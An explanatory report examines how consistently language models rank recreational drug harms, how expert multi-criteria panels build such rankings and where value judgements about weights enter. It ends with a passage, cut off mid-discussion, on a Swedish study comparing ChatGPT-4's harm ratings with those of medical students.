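# How consistently language models rank the harms of recreational drugs, and what values the rankings carry

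## What is being asked when a model is told to rank drugs by harm?

A drug harm ranking puts recreational drugs such as alcohol, cannabis and heroin in order of the damage they do. Panels of experts have drawn up several, mostly to inform drug policy. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce them too. These models are trained on large amounts of text and generate an answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness. Anyone can ask one, "Which is more harmful, alcohol or cannabis?" A good reply will contain plenty of facts about injury, dependence and death, but two people who agree on those facts can still answer differently because the question does not say which harms to count.

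### What "more harmful" leaves open

A request to rank drugs by harm leaves open, among other things, whose harm counts. Harm to users includes death, illness, dependence and loss of relationships. Harm to others includes injury, crime, family breakdown and economic cost. Alcohol causes a good deal of both. *Drug harms in Canada* (Crépault, Russell and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert panel gave it 79 points out of 100, about 52 of them for harm to users and 26 for harm to others. Someone deciding what to take at a party may care only about the harm to users.

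The number of users matters too. Per-user harm is the harm expected for one person who uses the drug, and population harm is the total across all its users in a society. *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, 2011) illustrates the difference with cyanide, which does more harm than alcohol to a person who swallows it but is a much smaller problem for society. As a first approximation, population harm is per-user harm multiplied by the amount of use. If cannabis did half as much harm per user as alcohol and had a quarter as many users, its total harm would be an eighth of alcohol's. The Canadian panel scored population harm and gave alcohol 79 points and cannabis 15, which does not mean that a drinker runs five times the risk of a cannabis user. The choice of measure can move a drug a long way up or down a list. Crépault and colleagues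 note that cigarettes rose from fifth place to second in an Australian ranking once the scores took account of how many people smoke.

Alcohol probably ranks as more harmful than cannabis both in total harm and in harm per user, though not by the same margin. *Cannabis use and cannabis use disorders and their treatment in the Europe* gives two reasons why the health effects of cannabis have looked modest compared with those of alcohol: fewer people use it regularly, and many of the risks appear to be lower. Only the second reason applies when comparing one user with another.

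A drug's harm also depends on dose and pattern of use. Dubljević (2018), in *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*, relays an objection by Parrott, a critic of an early British ranking, that chronic heavy drinkers had driven up alcohol's score. Parrott noted that researchers who study ecstasy use social drinkers as their healthy comparison group. Heavy cannabis use also differs greatly from occasional use. In a cohort of 11.6 million people, *Cannabis Use Disorder Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations and 5-Year Mortality* found that those who had needed hospital care for a cannabis use disorder were 2.8 times as likely to die within five years as the general population. These people already had serious problems, and the association does not show that cannabis caused their deaths. Still, a model asked to compare alcohol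 with cannabis could be comparing a weekly glass of wine with strong cannabis every day, or a daily bottle of spirits with one joint a year.

A ranking also depends on how it weighs immediate harm against long-term harm. Heroin kills many people quickly, by overdose, but even long-term use does little damage to the organs. Hardly anyone dies of a nicotine overdose, but smoking kills hundreds of thousands over the years through cancer and heart disease. Caulkins and colleagues use this comparison to argue that scientists could devise one scale on which heroin is more harmful and another on which tobacco is.

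Some harms come from the law as much as from the chemical. Crude methamphetamine laboratories pollute their surroundings, and legal manufacture would end that. Alcohol prohibition led to gang violence in the United States in the 1920s but does not in Saudi Arabia today. In Canada, where cannabis is legal, the drug's highest weighted score in the 2026 ranking was for organised crime, because criminal groups still run much of the remaining illegal market. Much of the evidence on cannabis and health comes from countries that banned the drug until very recently, so it describes use under prohibition.

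People often ask the question with a policy in mind. *Argumentation in anonymous online discussions about decriminalising cannabis use* found that supporters of decriminalisation in particular compared cannabis with alcohol, which the law treats far more leniently. A ranking cannot settle that dispute by itself. As Caulkins and colleagues put it, "Users may choose between drugs, but societies choose between policies." Someone can accept that alcohol does the most harm and still oppose banning it, because a ban would leave some of that harm in place and add some of its own. A harm ranking also leaves out any pleasure or relief a drug gives.

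Researchers can fill some of these gaps by giving more specific instructions. In *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, participants rated 28 substances from 1 to 10 for harm to the user. They also ranked seven groups of drugs by harm to society, which was defined to include the number of users, with separate rankings for the global and Swedish perspectives. The definition of harm to the user still doesn't specify a dose or a length of time.

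Members of the public have no such instructions to follow, and many now ask chatbots about drugs. *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (Triguero Roura and Mauro, 2026), published in JMIR Formative Research in October, reports an April 2026 survey of 995 US residents aged 18 to 29. Of the respondents, 32.3% had used generative AI for information about drugs or alcohol, and 48.2% of those users did so at least monthly. Nearly all of those users (92.8%) had looked for information on the consequences of use, the category closest to a question about harm. They rated chatbots as slightly more trustworthy on drugs than in general (3.66 against 3.51 on a five-point scale), but less helpful. The respondents came from an online panel, which may overstate use. More important here, the survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether the chatbots' answers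 were accurate. *Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately but lack medical nuance* (Petrova, 2026) describes an evaluation in which chatbot replies about addiction broadly matched national guidelines but often lacked the details of a person's situation. The questions did not ask for a ranking, but "more harmful" leaves out the same sort of details.

### How a model produces an answer

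A language model does not look up a stored ranking and print it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the procedure. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

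where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software then usually draws one token at random, with those probabilities as the odds, adds it to the text and starts again. A low temperature favours the leading token and a high one spreads the chances. In a worked example with four candidates, Hydari and Iqbal show the same leading token with a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2.

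The drug a model happens to name first can change the rest of its ranking. If a model that has written "The most harmful drug is" gives alcohol a probability of 0.6 and heroin 0.4, two fresh runs will name the same drug only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The model then continues from text that includes the name, so its justification will tend to fit that drug. A run that names alcohol might discuss deaths and costs across society, while one that names heroin might discuss overdose.

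Operators can switch off the random draw and always take the most likely token, which removes most, but not necessarily all, of the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a company's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely. With the random draw on, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of numerical noise mattered for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. A model's choices between closely matched options would therefore probably vary first. A chatbot's answers may also differ from one day to the next because of a new version of the model, a change to a web page it consults, or its memory of earlier conversations.

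### Four kinds of consistency

"Consistent" can mean several things here, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

Repeat consistency is whether a model gives the same ranking when asked the same question again in a new conversation. Wording consistency is whether the ranking stays the same when the phrasing, option order, answer format or language changes without changing the question's meaning. Listing cannabis before alcohol in the prompt should not affect the ranking, but adding "per user" may well change it, and rightly, because that asks a different question. When the original question is vague, it is hard to tell whether new wording changes its meaning, since different models, or the same model on different occasions, may interpret it differently.

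Studies do not always separate the effect of rewording a prompt from the variation that appears when the same prompt is repeated. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a "consistency rate" that covers changes to both the prompt and the random seed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) turns off random sampling before varying the wording, so that random variation is not mistaken for sensitivity to phrasing. Alternatively, a study can repeat each wording many times and check whether the rankings differ more between wordings than within one.

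Models agree with each other when they give the same ranking in response to the same question. Two models can disagree even if each one gives the same ranking every time it is asked.

A model's separate judgements are coherent if they all fit one ranking. They are incoherent if, for example, the model rates alcohol worse than cannabis, cannabis worse than tobacco and tobacco worse than alcohol. Asking for a single list cannot reveal such a cycle, because a list always puts the drugs in order, so the test is to ask about them two at a time. Five drugs make ten pairs and so 1,024 possible sets of answers, of which only 120 correspond to a ranking. Answering each pair at random would therefore produce a coherent set about 12% of the time.

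### Consistency and accuracy

None of the four is the same as accuracy, because a model can repeat the same error every time. There is now a fair amount of evidence that models do this, but it comes from tests with an answer key, mostly in science, law and medicine, rather than from drug rankings.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that has the same meaning in all 15 random samples and in the model's most likely answer. Such errors can be common on hard material. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on difficult science questions. When at least 80% of the model's repeated answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. The exact figure deserves some caution, because students on a graduate course ran the tests and did not record which version of the model they used.

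Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can make their mistakes more uniform. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on five tests, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match, for both sizes and on every test. On the science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, but because their remaining errors were more alike, more consistent answers from a reasoning model are weak evidence of better ones.

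Consistency under rewording has a similar weakness. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that among larger models, those with more consistent answers across paraphrases were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). Among small models, the more consistent ones were less accurate (−0.51), perhaps because the weakest gave the same wrong answer however the question was phrased.

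Taking the majority view of several models does not solve the problem either, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies that gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The nearest evidence on coherence is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which measured how steadily models applied a medical concept across related prompts. For a given level of medical knowledge, steadier models were more prone to known medical mistakes, although within any one model, steadiness on a concept did not predict where the mistakes fell.

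Unlike these tests, drug rankings have no complete answer key. Researchers can check a statement about overdose deaths per user, but no measurement can establish how much dependence should count compared with a traffic death. A ranking can therefore be accurate only relative to a stated question and stated priorities.

### Measuring how alike two rankings are

Researchers need a number for "nearly the same list", and a common choice is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of items and asks whether the two rankings put that pair in the same order. With *n* items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

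tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exact opposites, and it averages 0 for orders shuffled at random.

Suppose a model ranks five drugs twice, from most to least harmful. It first answers heroin, crack, alcohol, tobacco, cannabis, and then alcohol, heroin, crack, tobacco, cannabis. Of the ten possible pairs, only two change order (alcohol and heroin, alcohol and crack), so tau = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Although 80 per cent of the pairs agree, a user who wanted to know only the most harmful drug would be told heroin the first time and alcohol the second.

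Longer lists can overstate a model's consistency even more. Suppose a model ranks 20 drugs repeatedly, and the six most harmful and the six least harmful always keep their places while the middle eight come out in a random order each time. Those eight account for only 28 of the 190 pairs, and on average half of the 28 will be reversed between one run and the next. Tau then averages (176 − 14)/190, or about 0.85, even though the order of eight of the drugs is random. Nearly all of that figure comes from easy contrasts, such as heroin against magic mushrooms.

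If alcohol and cannabis are neighbours in a list of 20 drugs and swap places, only one pair changes order and tau is still 0.99. Testing whether a model ranks these two drugs consistently therefore requires counting how often that pair flips.

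## How do expert panels rank drugs, and where do their values enter?

Expert panels and chatbots both have to decide whose harm counts and how much when they rank drugs, but panels usually publish their decisions. Most of the best-known rankings come from multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), in which a panel scores each option on several criteria, weights the criteria and adds up the weighted scores. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) applied MCDA to drugs after decision-makers had used it to compare policies for disposing of nuclear waste.

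David Nutt advised the British government on drugs until late 2009, when the Home Secretary sacked him over his views on drug harms and drug policy, as Medical Xpress recounts in *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011). He then founded a committee of experts independent of the government. In June 2010 its members and two outside specialists met for one day and scored the harms of 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Alcohol scored highest, with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin (55), crack cocaine (54) and methamphetamine (33). Tobacco scored 26 and cannabis 20.

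### From criteria to a total

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), the British government's statutory advisers, had drawn up the 16 criteria the year before. Nine cover harm to users and seven cover harm to others. Choosing the criteria is nearly all judgement. A harm missing from the list does not affect the ranking, and one that falls under two criteria may be counted twice. ACMD's *Consideration of the use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2010) requires criteria that are complete and do not overlap, which is hard to achieve. Economic cost, for example, includes spending on health care and police, which overlaps with the separate criteria for physical damage and crime.

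Later panels changed the British list of criteria. A US panel added withdrawal and "legal consequences", meaning criminal records, imprisonment and the stigma that follows. The British list had included criminal records and prison under a broader heading, and the US panel made them part of a separate criterion. An illegal drug scores on this criterion largely because it is illegal. A Canadian panel also added withdrawal but dropped the British criterion for the decline of communities because its members thought it redundant.

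Evidence matters most at the next step, scoring. On each criterion, the panel scores drugs from 0, for no harm, to 100, for the drug it considers the worst. A drug half as harmful as the worst should get 50. Nutt and colleagues compared some of their panel's scores with outside data. Dependence scores correlated at 0.95 with rates of dependence in a US survey, though for only five drugs. Lethality scores correlated at 0.66 with published figures on lethal doses, for 12 drugs. Many criteria had no such data, and the panel settled those scores by discussion.

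Even with a good measurement, someone has to decide how steeply harm rises with the measured number, which the ACMD report calls a value judgement. For example, the ACMD proposed scoring the risk of fatal overdose from the ratio of the usual dose to the lethal dose. A drug with a lethal dose ten times the usual dose (a ratio of 1/10) would score 50, and one with a lethal dose three times the usual dose (1/3) would score 100. The second ratio is more than three times the first, but the score only doubles.

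A score of 100 can stand for very different amounts of harm on different criteria. The drug that does the most environmental damage gets 100 for it, and so does the drug that causes the most deaths. Panels deal with this by swing weighting. They weight each criterion by how much the step from no harm to the worst harm on it matters, compared with the same step on other criteria. The ACMD compares this to converting temperatures. Going from 0 to 100 degrees Celsius is a bigger change than going from 0 to 100 degrees Fahrenheit, so the two scales need a conversion factor. Panel members have to decide the conversion factors for drug harms themselves, whereas the one for temperature is a physical fact. The British panel's instructions told members to judge the size of each step and then answer the question "how much do you care about that difference?"

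They began with small groups of related criteria. Among the physical harms to users, they judged that the largest step was on drug-related mortality (deaths from causes such as road accidents, lung cancer and HIV) and set it at 100. They set drug-specific mortality (death from the drug's own toxicity) at 80. They then compared the top criteria from each group, and finally the worst harm to users with the worst harm to others. Software rescaled the weights to add up to 100. Economic cost got the largest weight (12.8), followed by injury to others (11.5) and crime (10.2), while drug-related mortality got 6.4 and drug-specific mortality 5.1. In total, harm to users got 46 points and harm to others got 54.

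The panel gave economic cost more weight than mortality, probably in part because a swing weight depends on how much the drugs differ in a type of harm as well as how important that harm is. It scored mortality as a risk to the individual user but economic cost as a total for the whole country.

The rest is arithmetic. If criterion *k* has weight *v_k*, as a share of 1, and drug *d* scores *s_dk* on it, the drug's total is

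H_d = Σ_k v_k × s_dk.

A drug that scores 50 on crime, for instance, receives 0.102 × 50 = 5.1 points for it. Adding up the points also assumes that a given score on one criterion matters equally whatever the drug scores on the others. The ACMD report states that its criteria met this condition. Caulkins and colleagues disagree, and their main example is dependence. Nobody would worry about a harmless substance that people could not give up, and arsenic is deadly but nobody craves it. A drug that is both harmful and hard to give up is worse than the sum of the two problems, but a weighted sum gives it the same points for dependence as an equally addictive harmless one. This objection seems logically sound to me, but nobody has shown how much it would change the ranking of real drugs.

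Finally, the panel can run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the weights to see whether the ranking changes. Nutt and colleagues found that heroin would overtake alcohol only if the weight on one of the mortality criteria rose by more than 15 points. Crack would take first place only if the weight on harm to users rose from 46 to nearly 70. They concluded that the model was "very stable".

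### Caring less about harm to others

The published part scores allow a closer look at that stability. Alcohol's 72 points consist of 26 for harm to users and 46 for harm to others. Heroin has 34 and 21, and crack has 37 and 17. Suppose someone accepts all the panel's scores but cares less than the panel did about harm to others, and multiplies that part by a number *w*. A *w* of 1 keeps the panel's own weighting, and a *w* of 0 ignores everyone except the user. The totals become

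alcohol = 26 + 46w
heroin = 34 + 21w
crack = 37 + 17w.

Alcohol and heroin tie when 26 + 46w = 34 + 21w, which gives w = 8/25 = 0.32. Alcohol ties with crack at w = 11/29, or about 0.38, and heroin ties with crack at w = 3/4.

| Value of *w* | Order, most harmful first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | Crack, heroin, alcohol |
| 0.32 to 0.38 | Crack, alcohol, heroin |
| 0.38 to 0.75 | Alcohol, crack, heroin |
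| Above 0.75 | Alcohol, heroin, crack |

The same scores can therefore produce four different orders, and the last is the reverse of the first (a Kendall's tau of −1). The crossing points are approximate because the published part scores are whole numbers. Heroin and crack score so closely that their crossing point could be some distance from 0.75.

A *w* of 0.38 is the same as raising the weight on harm to users from 46 to about 69, so the calculation agrees with the panel's own sensitivity analysis. That change would be drastic for a health minister but not for someone deciding which drug to take. With hardly any weight on harm to others, the British scores put alcohol well below crack and heroin.

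Real groups differ by about this much. *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* (Bonnet, Specka and colleagues, 2022) reports how 36 German addiction physicians and 44 patients in treatment for drug dependence weighted different kinds of harm. The physicians gave harm to others about 31% of the weight and the patients gave it 26%. An earlier panel of experts from across the EU had given it 47%. With the British part scores, the physicians' split gives a *w* of about 0.39, which puts alcohol barely ahead of crack. The patients' split gives about 0.31, which puts alcohol behind both crack and heroin. This is only a rough illustration, because the German surveys asked for weights directly and did not use swing weighting.

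One can also work backwards from a set of scores and a person's ranking to find the range of weights that would produce that ranking.

### One drug, two similar scores, different places

*US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (Broman et al., 2026) describes the first American MCDA, held over two days at Ohio State University in July 2024. Seventeen experts, including three who had recovered from problems with drugs or alcohol, scored 19 drugs on 18 criteria. Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid that was not on the British list, came first with 90 points, and alcohol came fifth. The Canadian panel of 20 experts met in Toronto four months later, scored 16 drugs on 16 criteria, and put alcohol first by a wide margin.

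| Drug | UK (2010) | US (2026) | Canada (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 (1st) | 73 (5th) | 79 (1st) |
| Heroin | 55 (2nd) | 82 (4th) | 33 (3rd), for all non-prescription opioids |
| Crack | 54 (3rd) | 83 (3rd) | Below the top six |
| Methamphetamine | 33 (4th) | 84 (2nd) | 19 (5th) |
| Tobacco | 26 (6th) | 35 (8th) | 45 (2nd) |
| Cannabis | 20 (8th) | 32 (10th) | 15 (6th) |

Alcohol's total scores from the British and American panels are almost the same, but they are on different scales. On each criterion, a panel gives 100 to the most harmful drug on its own list, so the scale depends on which drugs are listed.

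An invented example with two equally weighted criteria, overdose and injury to others, shows the effect. Heroin scores 100 on overdose and 20 on injury, and alcohol scores 25 and 100, so heroin's total is 60 and alcohol's is 62.5. The panel then adds fentanyl, which is twice as deadly as heroin and equal to it on injury. Fentanyl now scores 100 on overdose, so heroin drops to 50 and alcohol to 12.5. Because the overdose scale now covers twice the range of harm, the panel should double the weight on overdose, which makes the weights two thirds and one third after rescaling. Heroin now totals 40 and alcohol 41.7. Both have lost a third of their points, although neither has become any safer. Their order and the ratio between them are unchanged, but only because the panel adjusted the weight. Without that adjustment, heroin would total 35 and alcohol 56, and alcohol's lead would have grown from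 2.5 points to about 21.

Comparing the order of the drugs makes more sense. The British panel ranked alcohol, heroin, crack and methamphetamine as the four most harmful, in that order, and the US panel ranked the same four in reverse. Even so, Broman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the two sets of scores. Kendall's tau for the 14 drugs on both lists, calculated from the published totals, is about 0.7, though pairs that are easy to rank again raise the figure (mushrooms scored only 3 in the US). Alcohol's fall from first to fourth is the substantial part of the reversal, since the US scores put methamphetamine only one point above crack, and crack one point above heroin.

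When the US team reduced the weight on harm to users to zero, fentanyl still came first and alcohol still came fifth, so the balance between harm to users and harm to others does not explain alcohol's lower rank in the US. In Britain, alcohol had more than twice as many points for harm to others as any other drug. The two panels must have scored the drugs differently, or weighted the individual harms to others differently. Broman and colleagues point to the American epidemics of fentanyl and methamphetamine, which is a plausible explanation. But there has been only one such panel in the US, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the country and how much from the panel's members.

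Broman and colleagues also compared their panel's ranking with the Controlled Substances Act, the US law that sorts drugs into schedules. They scored each drug's legal status from 5 for the strictest schedule to 0 for unscheduled drugs such as alcohol. These scores had a correlation of −0.26 with the panel's ranking, a weak and, if anything, inverse relationship. The British panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.04 with UK law. The American comparison is slightly unfair because the schedules also depend on medical use, which the panel did not score.

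### Counting users and leaving out benefits

The British panel scored harm to users for one user at a time, but most of its criteria for harm to others indirectly reflected how many people used the drug. Its totals therefore measure neither per-user harm nor population harm. Caulkins and colleagues illustrate the problem with tobacco, which scored 26, and the sedative GHB, which scored 19. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 GHB users, and few people would believe that smoking did only a third more harm to society than GHB. The panel had judged the two drugs equally harmful to each user. Tobacco had 170 times as many users, but this could affect only its score for harm to others, and most of the harm from smoking falls on smokers.

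In *The Australian drug harms ranking study*, Bonomo, Norman and colleagues (2019) ranked drugs with and without adjusting for prevalence. Their 25 experts first scored each drug's harm to a single user, and the researchers then multiplied those scores by the drug's prevalence. This adjustment moved cigarettes up to second place and cannabis from outside the top five to fourth, ahead of heroin. Alcohol came first in both rankings, but the panel defined "alcohol" as drinking above the official low-risk guidelines.

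To measure population harm, the Canadian panel took the number of users into account on every criterion. This required some guesswork, because official surveys did not cover every illegal drug. Crépault and colleagues report that some members thought the estimate for methamphetamine was too low, and that a higher estimate would have moved the drug above cocaine into fourth place.

The US panel's approach is less clear. Some members wanted the severity of a harm and the number of people affected to be separate criteria. The facilitator, Lawrence Phillips, said that earlier panels had considered both together when they defined harm, and the US panel did the same. His account does not match the published descriptions of the earlier work. The ACMD report describes the user criteria as covering the degree of individual harm, and the Australian definition explicitly excludes prevalence. It is also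 unclear how fully the US panel took the number of people affected into account. Crack scored ten points more than alcohol, and tobacco came eighth, which would be surprising if the number of users had counted in full.

None of these panels scored benefits. Nutt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that all drugs have some benefit for users, at least at first, and that alcohol and tobacco also provide jobs and tax revenue. Leaving benefits out amounts to giving them a weight of zero. Caulkins and colleagues point out that alcohol is legal because people give weight to its pleasures, while drug policy ignores the pleasures of most other drugs. They accept that politics works this way but do not think an analysis should.

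Scoring benefits would introduce new disagreements. In the German surveys, patients and physicians gave similar ratings to the harms of heroin, cocaine, nicotine and cannabis, but patients rated the benefits of all four significantly higher. Bonnet and colleagues attributed this to a bias caused by addiction. They may be right, but the patients also knew from experience what the drugs did for them.

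### How independent the rankings are

Alcohol came first in the British, EU, Australian, New Zealand and Canadian analyses. Broman and colleagues report correlations of 0.72 to 0.89 with the earlier panels. They treat these correlations as evidence that the findings are valid, since the findings now combine the judgements of more than 100 experts.

These are not independent replications, however. Phillips co-authored the British study and helped to run it, and he later facilitated the Canadian and US meetings. His $10,000 fee in the US also covered analysing the results and writing the first draft of them. Nutt was one of three facilitators in Australia, though the facilitators there did not score the drugs. Both men co-authored the Canadian paper and helped to adapt its criteria. The US panel departed from the British order under the same facilitator. But all the panels started from much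 the same criteria and followed the same procedure, so a flaw in either would probably affect them all.

Other methods have often put a different drug first. In 2007 Nutt and other colleagues averaged ratings from 0 to 3 on nine criteria, and heroin ranked highest. A Dutch panel that also used four-point ratings gave its highest score to crack, both for individuals and for the population. For *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* (2020), Bonnet, Specka and colleagues sent questionnaires to German addiction physicians, who did not meet to agree on the answers, and used 101 of the replies. The physicians rated five broad types of harm on a five-point scale, and a second survey of 36 physicians supplied the weights. Crack, methamphetamine and heroin ranked above alcohol, and cannabis was 16th of 30 substances. However, according to the German team, a French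 expert survey that did not use MCDA put alcohol first.

The scale may explain part of the difference. If one drug costs a country ten times as much as another, a panel that scores from 0 to 100 can give them 100 and 10. On a scale from 0 to 3, the costlier drug can get at most 3, and the other may well get 1 or 2. Short scales therefore hide large differences, such as alcohol's lead in harm to others. In the 2007 ranking, the highest total was about three times the lowest, compared with 14 times in 2010.

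In the German survey, physicians rated crack and methamphetamine above alcohol on all five types of harm, so no choice of weights could have put alcohol first. When Bonnet and colleagues replaced the physicians' weights with those of the EU panel, the order barely changed. The weights matter a great deal in the British data, where alcohol is far ahead on harm to others but behind some drugs on harm to users, and much less when the same drugs score highest on every type of harm.

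Anyone who compares a chatbot's ranking with expert rankings therefore has to say which ones, because some put crack or fentanyl first and others put alcohol first.

### The dispute over ranking drugs at all

Caulkins and colleagues think that even a perfect ranking would be the wrong tool for drug policy. On the British scores, a law that banned every drug above a threshold between 27 and 54 would ban crack and allow powder cocaine. The ban would achieve little, since crack is easy to make from powder cocaine. Instead of a single score, they propose a table with a column for each type of harm and a row for each drug in a particular setting, so street heroin and prescribed heroin would have separate rows. Policymakers could then see what a change in the law might do, and would apply their own weights to the harms.

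In a 2011 commentary on the British study, Stephen Rolles and Fiona Measham also objected that it mixed harm to individuals with harm to the population. As Crépault and colleagues quote them, drug harm is "pharmacology translated through a complex prism of social, behavioral, and environmental variables", and policy shapes those variables. In *The concept of 'drug harms'*, Cohen, a former director of the Centre for Drug Research at the University of Amsterdam, welcomes the challenge to the rankings built into the law but argues that experts cannot validly rank harm without a definition that quantifies it.

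Nutt answered Caulkins and colleagues in the journal *Addiction*, under the title "Let not the best be the enemy of the good". According to Medical Xpress, he defended the 2007 model as imperfect but "good enough to be useful". He also pointed out that legal classifications already reduce each drug to a single point on a scale, so politicians are used to such estimates. Two Canadian researchers, Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, supported him, arguing that most drug policy ignored evidence and that even a flawed scale would be a great improvement. Caulkins and colleagues replied that if the public has trouble with several dimensions of harm, that is "a hurdle to overcome" and no reason to settle for a single dimension.

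Nutt's defence is strongest as a criticism of existing law. A government that puts cannabis in the same class as heroin has also ranked them, usually with less explanation of how it did so. The defence is weaker against the criticism that the rankings mix individual and population harm, which later researchers have largely accepted. In response, the Australian team added its second analysis, and the Canadian team, which included Nutt and Phillips, took the number of users into account throughout. Crépault and colleagues also accept that their scores partly reflect Canadian policy, and they interpret alcohol's high score as a sign that governments have failed to regulate it properly.

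Better data and clearer definitions cannot settle the weights, as people who use MCDA acknowledge. The ACMD report states that no evidence can show whether drug-related crime matters more or less than drug-related mortality. Nutt and colleagues wrote in 2010 that future work would try weights from the public as well as from experts. In 2026, Broman and colleagues were still recommending a public consultation on the weights, and suggested that politicians, police officers and people who use drugs might all choose different ones.

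## Does a model give the same ranking when it is asked again?

A chatbot writes a new ranking for everyone who asks, whereas an expert panel's ranking stands until another panel produces one. The best available evidence on how much a chatbot's rankings vary comes from *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, which Isak Näslund and three colleagues in northern Sweden published in September 2026. The researchers used ChatGPT-4, which was the newest version when the students answered in September and October 2023, but OpenAI has replaced it several times since.

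### What the students and ChatGPT answered

Of the 186 final-year medical students at Umeå University, 110 completed the survey. They rated the 28 substances out of 10 for harm to users, skipping any they did not know, and ranked the seven classes of drugs by harm to society. The researchers pasted the same text into ChatGPT repeatedly until they had 40 completed surveys, which they call response sets.

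The students and ChatGPT had similar overall averages, at 6.7 and 6.4. Both put heroin, crack and fentanyl at the top, but much of the rest of their rankings differed.

| Harm to users | Students | ChatGPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Heroin | Fentanyl |
| Fourth place | Cocaine | Bath salts (synthetic stimulants such as mephedrone) |
| Fifth place | Amphetamine and methamphetamine, rated as one item | The same item, tied with alcohol |
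| Alcohol | Tenth | Tied for fifth |
| Three lowest | Snus (Swedish oral tobacco), laughing gas, cannabis | Magic mushrooms, DMT, LSD |

ChatGPT gave cannabis a lower average score than the students did, but only the students had it among their three lowest-scoring drugs, because ChatGPT scored the psychedelics even lower.

The students and ChatGPT ranked all seven drug classes in the same order for harm to society worldwide, with alcohol first, cannabis sixth and psychedelics last. When the question was about Sweden, both kept those three classes in the same places, but the students ranked injectable and prescription opioids higher than ChatGPT did, and stimulants and benzodiazepines lower.

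Näslund and colleagues also compared these results with the expert panels' rankings. On harm to users, the British, EU, Australian and New Zealand panels all placed alcohol fourth, so ChatGPT came closer to them than the students did. The panels, like ChatGPT, ranked hallucinogens near the bottom. They placed cannabis higher than ChatGPT did: 12th of 20 substances in Britain, 7th of 20 in the EU, 15th of 22 in Australia and 9th of 23 in New Zealand. Bonnet and colleagues report that German addiction physicians also put cannabis in the middle, about level with benzodiazepines. Positions on different lists are only roughly comparable, though. The Australian and New Zealand lists included kava, which ranked near the bottom, but the Swedish list did not, so it had one fewer drug that cannabis could rank above.

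The gap looks wider for harm to society. Only two of the 23 substances on the New Zealand list and four of the 20 on the British list ranked above cannabis, while ChatGPT put five of its seven classes above cannabis. A class can contain several drugs, so these counts are not exactly comparable. Still, Näslund and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT agreed closely with the experts on both kinds of harm seems too generous for cannabis.

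### Forty answers from five conversations

All of these ChatGPT results are averages over 40 response sets, which the researchers collected in only five conversations. Three conversations supplied ten sets each, one supplied six and one supplied four. The sets are therefore a weaker test of repeat consistency than 40 separate conversations would be.

A model's input includes its earlier answers in the same conversation, so by the second survey ChatGPT's input already contained a completed copy. It could have repeated the old numbers with small changes, which would make it look more consistent than it is. It could also have changed the numbers to simulate a different respondent each time. Näslund and colleagues acknowledge that the shared conversations may have reduced the variation, and they recommend that future studies use a separate conversation for each response set.

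A standard correction for clustered data gives an idea of how much this matters. If answers within a conversation have a correlation of ρ, then *n* answers in clusters of size *m* carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Here *n* is 40. The clusters vary in size, and the appropriate average, which gives larger conversations more weight, is 8.8. With a ρ of 0.5, the 40 response sets would be worth about eight independent ones, and with a ρ of 0.9 about five. The article does not report ρ, but a high value would be no surprise when the model can copy from itself.

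ChatGPT's lower standard deviation (a measure of spread), 0.8 compared with the students' 1.8, also does not show that it is steadier than they are. ChatGPT's figure reflects one model answering the same questions repeatedly, while the students' figure reflects differences between people who each took the survey only once.

### Why a steady average can hide an unsteady order

Näslund and colleagues describe the 0.8 as variation across repeated outputs but do not explain in the article how they calculated it. It could be the spread of 40 overall averages, one for each response set, or the typical spread of the scores for a single drug. The second seems more likely, given the students' figure of 1.8. If that were the spread of the students' personal averages, about one student in six would have averaged above 8.5 over the whole list and another one in six below 4.9, which seems too extreme.

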